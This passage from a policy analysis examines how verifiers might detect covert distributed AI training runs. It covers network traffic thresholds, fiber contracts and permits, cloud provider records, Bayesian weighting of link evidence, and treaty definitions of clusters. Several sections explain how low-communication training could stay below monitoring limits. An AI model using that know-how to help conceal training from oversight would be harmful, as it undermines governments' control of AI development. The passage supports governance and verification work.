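| DiLoCo, while exchanging updates | About 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes per second |
| DiLoCo, between exchanges | None |

DiLoCo cut the total transfer from over 10 terabytes to around 100 gigabytes. The run was still easy to detect because its spikes were at least 15,000 times the average rate of text inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest raising an alert when traffic stays above 1 megabyte per second or exceeds 2 gigabytes in an hour. Loading a finished model onto the chips would also trigger this alert, so a real system would need an exception for it.

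The test was too small to show whether software could identify DiLoCo by the timing of its exchanges. An update for an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, so 100 gigabytes probably represents only a handful of exchanges. Sarbakysh and Moskvin themselves list several limits, including the controlled setting, the small number of chips and the 15-second sampling, which made the rapid bursts of ordinary training look like a flat line. Their software runs on the developer's machines, so a verifier would have to trust its reports or find a way to check them.

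### From a cluster to a backbone

Sarbakysh and Moskvin could detect DiLoCo because the link carried almost no other traffic. Its spikes reached 1.2 to 1.6 Gbps. On CESNET's link, that would be only 6 to 8% of the average traffic leaving Prague, and much larger peaks unrelated to model training occurred on the same day.

The proposed alert would be useless on a backbone. Arelion's figures put a high-definition video stream at about 5 Mbps, or 2.25 gigabytes an hour, so one person watching a film would exceed the 2-gigabyte limit. A verifier could raise the limit, but companies routinely send hundreds of gigabytes when they back up or copy large datasets, often on a regular schedule.

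An observer on a backbone also knows less about the machines at each end than these researchers did. Jiang and colleagues had a list of the chips and a map of their connections, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin knew what each machine was running. An internet address may identify the company that holds it without showing whether the machine behind it contains AI chips. Data from one training run may also travel over several paths, so a carrier on one of them would have an incomplete record.

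The search is easier if the verifier already suspects two particular sites. The carrier could then look only at flows between their addresses, which would exclude nearly all the video and business traffic. If the remaining flows had equal volumes in both directions and repeated at regular intervals, the verifier would have good reason to ask the company for an explanation. This approach requires a list of large AI sites, so it could help confirm a suspected connection but would be less useful for finding unknown sites.

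### Sharing records between cloud providers

A developer that rents chips from several cloud providers leaves part of the evidence with each one. Kryś and colleagues think a provider might detect a training run split across providers from the volume of data its chips exchange and the addresses they contact. They expect this to be difficult unless providers share information. One provider may know that a customer's chips regularly send data to an address at a competitor, but only the competitor knows whether that address belongs to another group of AI chips or to a storage system.

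Cooperation matters more for low-communication training because its exchanges are infrequent. Kryś and colleagues report that INTELLECT-1, the 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, synchronized only once every 38 minutes. That is about 38 times a day, compared with about 700 times an hour for a synchronized run with five-second steps. An observer would need many hours of records to establish that INTELLECT-1's exchanges were regular.

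The volume of traffic was also small. INTELLECT-1 sent 8-bit numbers, so one full update was about 10 gigabytes. Sending one every 38 minutes averages about 35 Mbps, or seven high-definition video streams. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) considers traffic monitoring a weak measure and chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections stronger ones.

If providers did share records, they could do most of the recognition inside their own data centers, where methods like *LLMPrism* work best. Each provider could identify the training jobs on its chips and list the outside addresses they contacted. A verifier could then compare the lists to find pairs of jobs that regularly exchanged data, without picking a training run out of all the traffic on a backbone. This approach wouldn't work the same way for a company like Google that owns both sites and the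 network between them, because no outside provider would hold the records.

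## What a link between two sites shows about their use

A verifier who has found a link between two AI sites still has to work out what the link is for. It helps to keep three claims apart:

1. A link joins the two sites.
2. The link could carry a joint training run.
3. A joint training run took place.

Fiber evidence can nearly prove the first claim if the verifier can trace the fiber into both buildings and knows whose chips are inside.

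Whether a link could carry a joint training run depends on how the sites would train. To synchronize a trillion-parameter model at every five-second step, two sites need at least 3.2 Tbps. If they exchange 4-bit updates every 100 steps, they need only 8 Gbps, a four-hundredth as much. Many ordinary business connections could carry that, so showing that a link could carry a joint run means little unless the verifier specifies the run. Capacity is more useful for ruling runs out. For example, two sites with only 400 Gbps between them can't be synchronizing that model every five seconds.

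The third claim is about what the sites did, which a link's capacity doesn't show. Microsoft announced its Fairwater link about five months before the Wisconsin site opened, so during those months the link wasn't evidence of a joint training run. Gemini 1.0 Ultra was trained across multiple sites, apparently without needing a new link.

### Other uses for a large link

When Dwarkesh Patel toured the Atlanta site, he asked Microsoft's Satya Nadella whether the bandwidth between the two regions was a bet on a model so large that it would need both. Nadella said the goal was to combine the sites for a large training job, but that Microsoft would also use them to generate training data and run finished models. "It's not like it's going to be used only for one workload forever," he said.

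Scott Guthrie said on the same tour that the company tries to increase its training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months. At that pace, a site built for the largest training run will be too small for the next one within a couple of years and will probably be used for other work. A fiber lease can last 20 years, so the link may remain in place long after its original purpose has ended.

The table gives rough data rates for other uses, mostly for a company with one trillion-parameter model. The assumptions are only examples.

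| Use | Assumption | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copying training data | One petabyte a day | 93 Gbps |
| Backing up a training run | A 6-terabyte copy every ten minutes | 80 Gbps |
| Updating a site that generates training data | One terabyte of new weights every ten minutes | 13 Gbps |
| Serving text to users | 10 million tokens per second | 0.3 Gbps |
| Serving video to users | One million high-definition streams | 5 Tbps |

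Without the video, all of these uses together need about 190 Gbps, which fits on one 400 Gbps wavelength. Almost any pair of AI sites with the same owner would have a reason to buy a link of that size. A link that carries one petabit per second is much harder to explain by these uses, since even the video would use only 0.5% of its capacity. But a cloud company may need more capacity because it has many customers and models, and it may also buy capacity years early or keep a spare route in case of a fiber cut.

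### How much a link should change the estimate

A verifier can combine these considerations using Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence. This example uses invented percentages to show the arithmetic.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs of AI sites are training a model together, and that 80% of those pairs have a petabit link, as do 5% of the other 900. Then 80 jointly training pairs and 45 others have such a link. If a verifier finds a petabit link between two sites, the chance that they are training a model together is 80 out of 125, or 64%.

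Suppose the verifier instead finds a 100 Gbps wavelength between two sites. If 95% of the jointly training pairs and 80% of the other pairs have one, that makes 95 jointly training pairs and 720 others with such a link. The chance that the two sites are training jointly is then 95 out of 815, or 12%, barely above the starting 10%.

The general formula uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

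new odds = old odds × (share of jointly training pairs with the link / share of other pairs with it)

For the petabit link, the old odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 80/5, or 16. The new odds are 16 to 9, which is again a probability of 64%. For the wavelength, the ratio is only about 1.2. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more common the link is among sites that train together than among sites that don't, so a link that nearly every joint run needs can still be almost useless as evidence.

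The next table changes the invented numbers while keeping the 10% starting point.

| What the verifier finds | Jointly training pairs | Other pairs | New chance of joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A petabit link | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| No petabit link | 20% | 95% | 2% |
| A 100 Gbps wavelength | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| A petabit link, if many joint runs use low-communication training | 40% | 5% | 47% |
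| A petabit link, if such links become common for other work | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Enough fiber for a petabit, lit or unlit | 90% | 40% | 20% |

The last row applies when a verifier can count fibers but can't see how many the company has lit. A petabit takes about 20 fiber pairs, a normal order for the largest cloud companies, so that much dark fiber is much weaker evidence than a petabit of working equipment.

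The verifier's initial estimate of the chance of multi-site training matters as much as the link. If that estimate is 2%, perhaps because the two sites have different owners, a petabit link raises it to only 25%. For two big training campuses owned by one AI company, the estimate might start at 50%, and the same link would raise it to 94%.

A verifier can easily count the same evidence twice. For example, a fiber contract and a digging permit for the same route are both evidence of a single link. Multiplying the odds by 16 for each document, rather than once for the link, would give a probability of 97% instead of 64%.

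Nobody can yet replace the invented percentages with measured ones, because that would require a list of site pairs with known links and training histories, and companies have confirmed only a few multi-site runs.

### The 2024 inference about Microsoft

In October 2024, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he thought Microsoft and OpenAI had worked out how to train across multiple data centers. He pointed to contracts worth more than $10 billion that Microsoft had signed with Lumen, Zayo and other fiber companies, and to permits that showed crews digging between certain data centers. He concluded "with fairly high accuracy" that Microsoft was connecting five regions, each containing one or more sites.

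Microsoft announced the link between Atlanta and Wisconsin 13 months later.

| Dylan Patel's claim in 2024 | What has come out since |
|---|---|
| Microsoft was joining distant data centers to train models | Microsoft announced a link for this purpose in November 2025 and later told investors that it had connected both sites |
| It was joining five regions | The announcement names two Fairwater sites and mentions older supercomputers without saying where they are |
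| The fiber contracts exceeded $10 billion | Lumen's $8.5 billion of contracts covered several customers, so they don't confirm a figure for Microsoft alone |
| The sites would draw well over a gigawatt | Epoch AI's estimate for the two Fairwater sites in July 2026 is about 1 gigawatt |
| Microsoft and OpenAI knew how to train across data centers | OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters; Microsoft's announcements name no model trained at both Fairwater sites |

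The inference was right about what Microsoft was building and why, over a year before the company said so. This supports the method and shows that contracts and permits can reveal a plan while the sites are still under construction.

The inference from buying fiber to knowing how to train over it was weaker. Patel put Microsoft's own capital spending at $50 billion to $80 billion, and a company with that budget might buy fiber before it knew how well multi-site training would work. He didn't know how much efficiency a multi-site run would lose, and when the host suggested 20% or 50%, he said you would need "the secrets" to answer. GPT-4.5 supports his view that OpenAI could train on several clusters, but it doesn't show that the run used the new fiber or that the clusters were in different regions. It is also unproved that Microsoft connected five sites, though it may well have.

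Patel also had evidence besides the fiber. SemiAnalysis tracks data center construction and chip supply, and he knew that Microsoft was building very large clusters for OpenAI. In terms of the example, his starting probability was probably much closer to 50% than to 10%. A verifier who had only the permits should have been less confident.

This was an easy test, because Microsoft wasn't trying to hide the project. It dealt with well-known carriers, the permits were public, and it eventually advertised the network to customers and investors. The result is weak evidence of how well the method would work against a government or company that wanted to keep a training run secret. It is also a single case, and people are more likely to remember a prediction that came true than one that failed.

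Patel himself doubted that outsiders could do the same in China. He said they probably wouldn't notice even a 10-gigawatt data center there, because the country builds so much heavy industry and adds so much power every year. If he is right, a fiber route would be no easier to spot.

### How verification proposals treat links

The most precise rule about links comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Countries would have to register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together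 cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The treaty treats chips as one networked cluster if they meet any of three conditions:

- They are in the same place.
- The total bandwidth between the machines that hold them is more than 25 Gbps.
- They are networked to perform workloads together.

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 25 Gbps because that is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary people wouldn't break the rule by accident. They also wanted the limit to be low enough to make it hard to train a model across many small groups of chips.

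The 25 Gbps condition doesn't affect whether a country has to register large sites, since each is far above the size limit on its own. The condition matters for small groups of chips, but low-communication training can keep the links between them below 25 Gbps. Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo stayed far below that bandwidth, and even the trillion-parameter example can run on 8 Gbps. The third condition would still cover such a run, but a verifier would then have to show that the chips were working together, which is much harder than measuring a link.

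MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges this gap. The paper reviews research on distributed training and presents a simulator built to predict how well these methods would work at larger scales. MIRI then changed the definition to cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of a secret run and forces the developer to use five times as many small clusters. MIRI tightened the hardware limit but left the bandwidth limit at 25 Gbps, which suggests that it doesn't expect a rule about links to stop low-communication training.

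A 2023 US executive order required cloud companies to report clusters with more than 100 Gbps of networking and over 10²⁰ operations per second of computing power (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The government revoked the order in January 2025.

Other proposals give links a smaller or different role. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect violations, including satellite images, energy monitoring and inspections, but none relies on fiber between sites. The paper mentions networking as something an agreement might limit, so a data center could commit a violation by exceeding the limit. The listed method closest to using fiber contracts as evidence is financial intelligence, in which banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. Wasil and colleagues also warn that the methods a country can use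 without the other side's permission work less well when a developer spreads its chips over many smaller sites.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), pessimistically assume that training across many sites will reduce efficiency very little, in which case inspectors would have to check small data centers as well as large ones. They think countries can learn the broad shape of each other's activities on their own, such as investments in chips and power, but can't reliably learn what the chips are computing. Likewise, evidence from fiber can show that a country is connecting its AI sites, but a verifier needs the country's cooperation to find out what runs on them.

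*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines a large cluster by its total computing power and single controller, even if the chips are in many places. Under this definition, two sites that belong to one company can form a single cluster whatever the size of the link between them. The paper divides the verifier's job into checking declared uses of AI chips and checking that there are no undeclared uses. A link could help with the second task if it led from a known site to an unknown one.

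Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, one of which uses network taps, devices vetted by both sides that intercept the data passing between AI chips. Software would then check whether the data matched the work the operator had declared. Unlike a fiber count, this would be direct evidence of what the chips were doing. But they list both the taps and the analysis among the problems researchers still have to solve.

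Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would limit the link's bandwidth as a control, using the kind of limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin studied. Chips in a group of, say, 128 could communicate quickly with each other, but very little data could enter or leave the group. An inspector could then check that the limit was working instead of inferring what an unrestricted link had carried.

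A bandwidth limit between sites might still distinguish inference from low-communication training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that text inference on 72 chips needs about 11 megabits per second. The trillion-parameter training example needs 1.6 gigabits per second, over 140 times as much, even with 4-bit numbers and 500 steps between exchanges. A developer could narrow this gap by accepting slower training, a smaller model or stronger compression, so the limit would need regular review.

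### What declarations, inspections and carrier reports would add

An agreement could require operators to declare every link that leaves a large AI site, including where it ends, its capacity and its purpose. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes partway by requiring countries to list the "associated interconnects" of their registered chips and update the register at least every 90 days. The draft doesn't specify whether these include fiber to other cities, but negotiators could easily add that.

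Fiber evidence would be much more useful if operators had to declare the links between their data centers. An undeclared link would then be a violation whether or not anyone trained a model over it, so a verifier would only have to prove that the link exists, which is what permits, contracts and cable maps show best. Without such a rule, a verifier who finds a link has to argue about its purpose.

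Inspectors could check a declaration by counting the wavelengths in use where the cables enter the building. Suppose a site's only outside connection were one 100 Gbps wavelength. The 16-terabit gradient of a trillion-parameter model would take 160 seconds to send, as long as 32 training steps of five seconds each. The inspectors could rule out training that synchronizes that model with another site at every step, but not training that synchronizes it every 100 steps.

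Reports from carriers would provide a check that doesn't depend on the AI company's honesty, and they could lead inspectors to an undeclared site. Inspecting the cable entries would cover the fiber that AI companies own, which carriers' reports leave out.

Cloud computing provides a partial model for this. Ansari rates cloud providers' records as ready to use now, because the companies already log chip-hours, network layout and bandwidth for billing and other business purposes. Software trained on data from a research supercomputer has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy, using signals that include network bandwidth. The accuracy drops when a customer divides the training among several providers, and records of the links between them would help most in that case.

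None of these measures would prove that a joint run took place. To prove it, inspectors would need evidence from the chips, such as activity logs, or would need to rerun part of the declared work and check whether it gives the same result. They could still use a list of declared links to decide which sites to examine together.

### Would fiber give away a hidden run?

The argument in Transformer that fiber construction would expose a training run split over many small sites has support beyond the size of Epoch AI's 120-pair example. Even if the long-distance fiber is already in the ground, a developer that uses more sites needs more branches dug to connect them. Low-communication training reduces the need for fiber, but it loses efficiency as the number of model copies grows. A developer that used it across thousands of small sites might have to buy far more chips, which governments can also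 track.

The best reply is that the argument depends on the developer having inconsistent motives. A developer that splits up a training run to avoid attention has already put secrecy ahead of efficiency, and would probably choose a low-communication method for the same reason. Scher and Thiergart expect that if an agreement banned large training runs, violations would tend to be covert and might be highly distributed. A site in such a run may need only an ordinary business connection, and its branch cable would be one of thousands built that year.

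On balance, the reply is stronger. Fiber construction is most likely to expose a very large synchronized run by a company that isn't hiding it, as happened with Microsoft, and least likely to expose the deliberately hidden run that the Transformer article discusses. The article's remarks on Microsoft's fiber contracts come from Dylan Patel's 2024 interview, so they aren't separate evidence that the method works.

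However, the article's main argument, that very few companies own enough chips to train a leading model, doesn't depend on fiber. A government could track those companies' chip purchases just as well if their sites exchanged only a few gigabits per second over 20-year-old cables.
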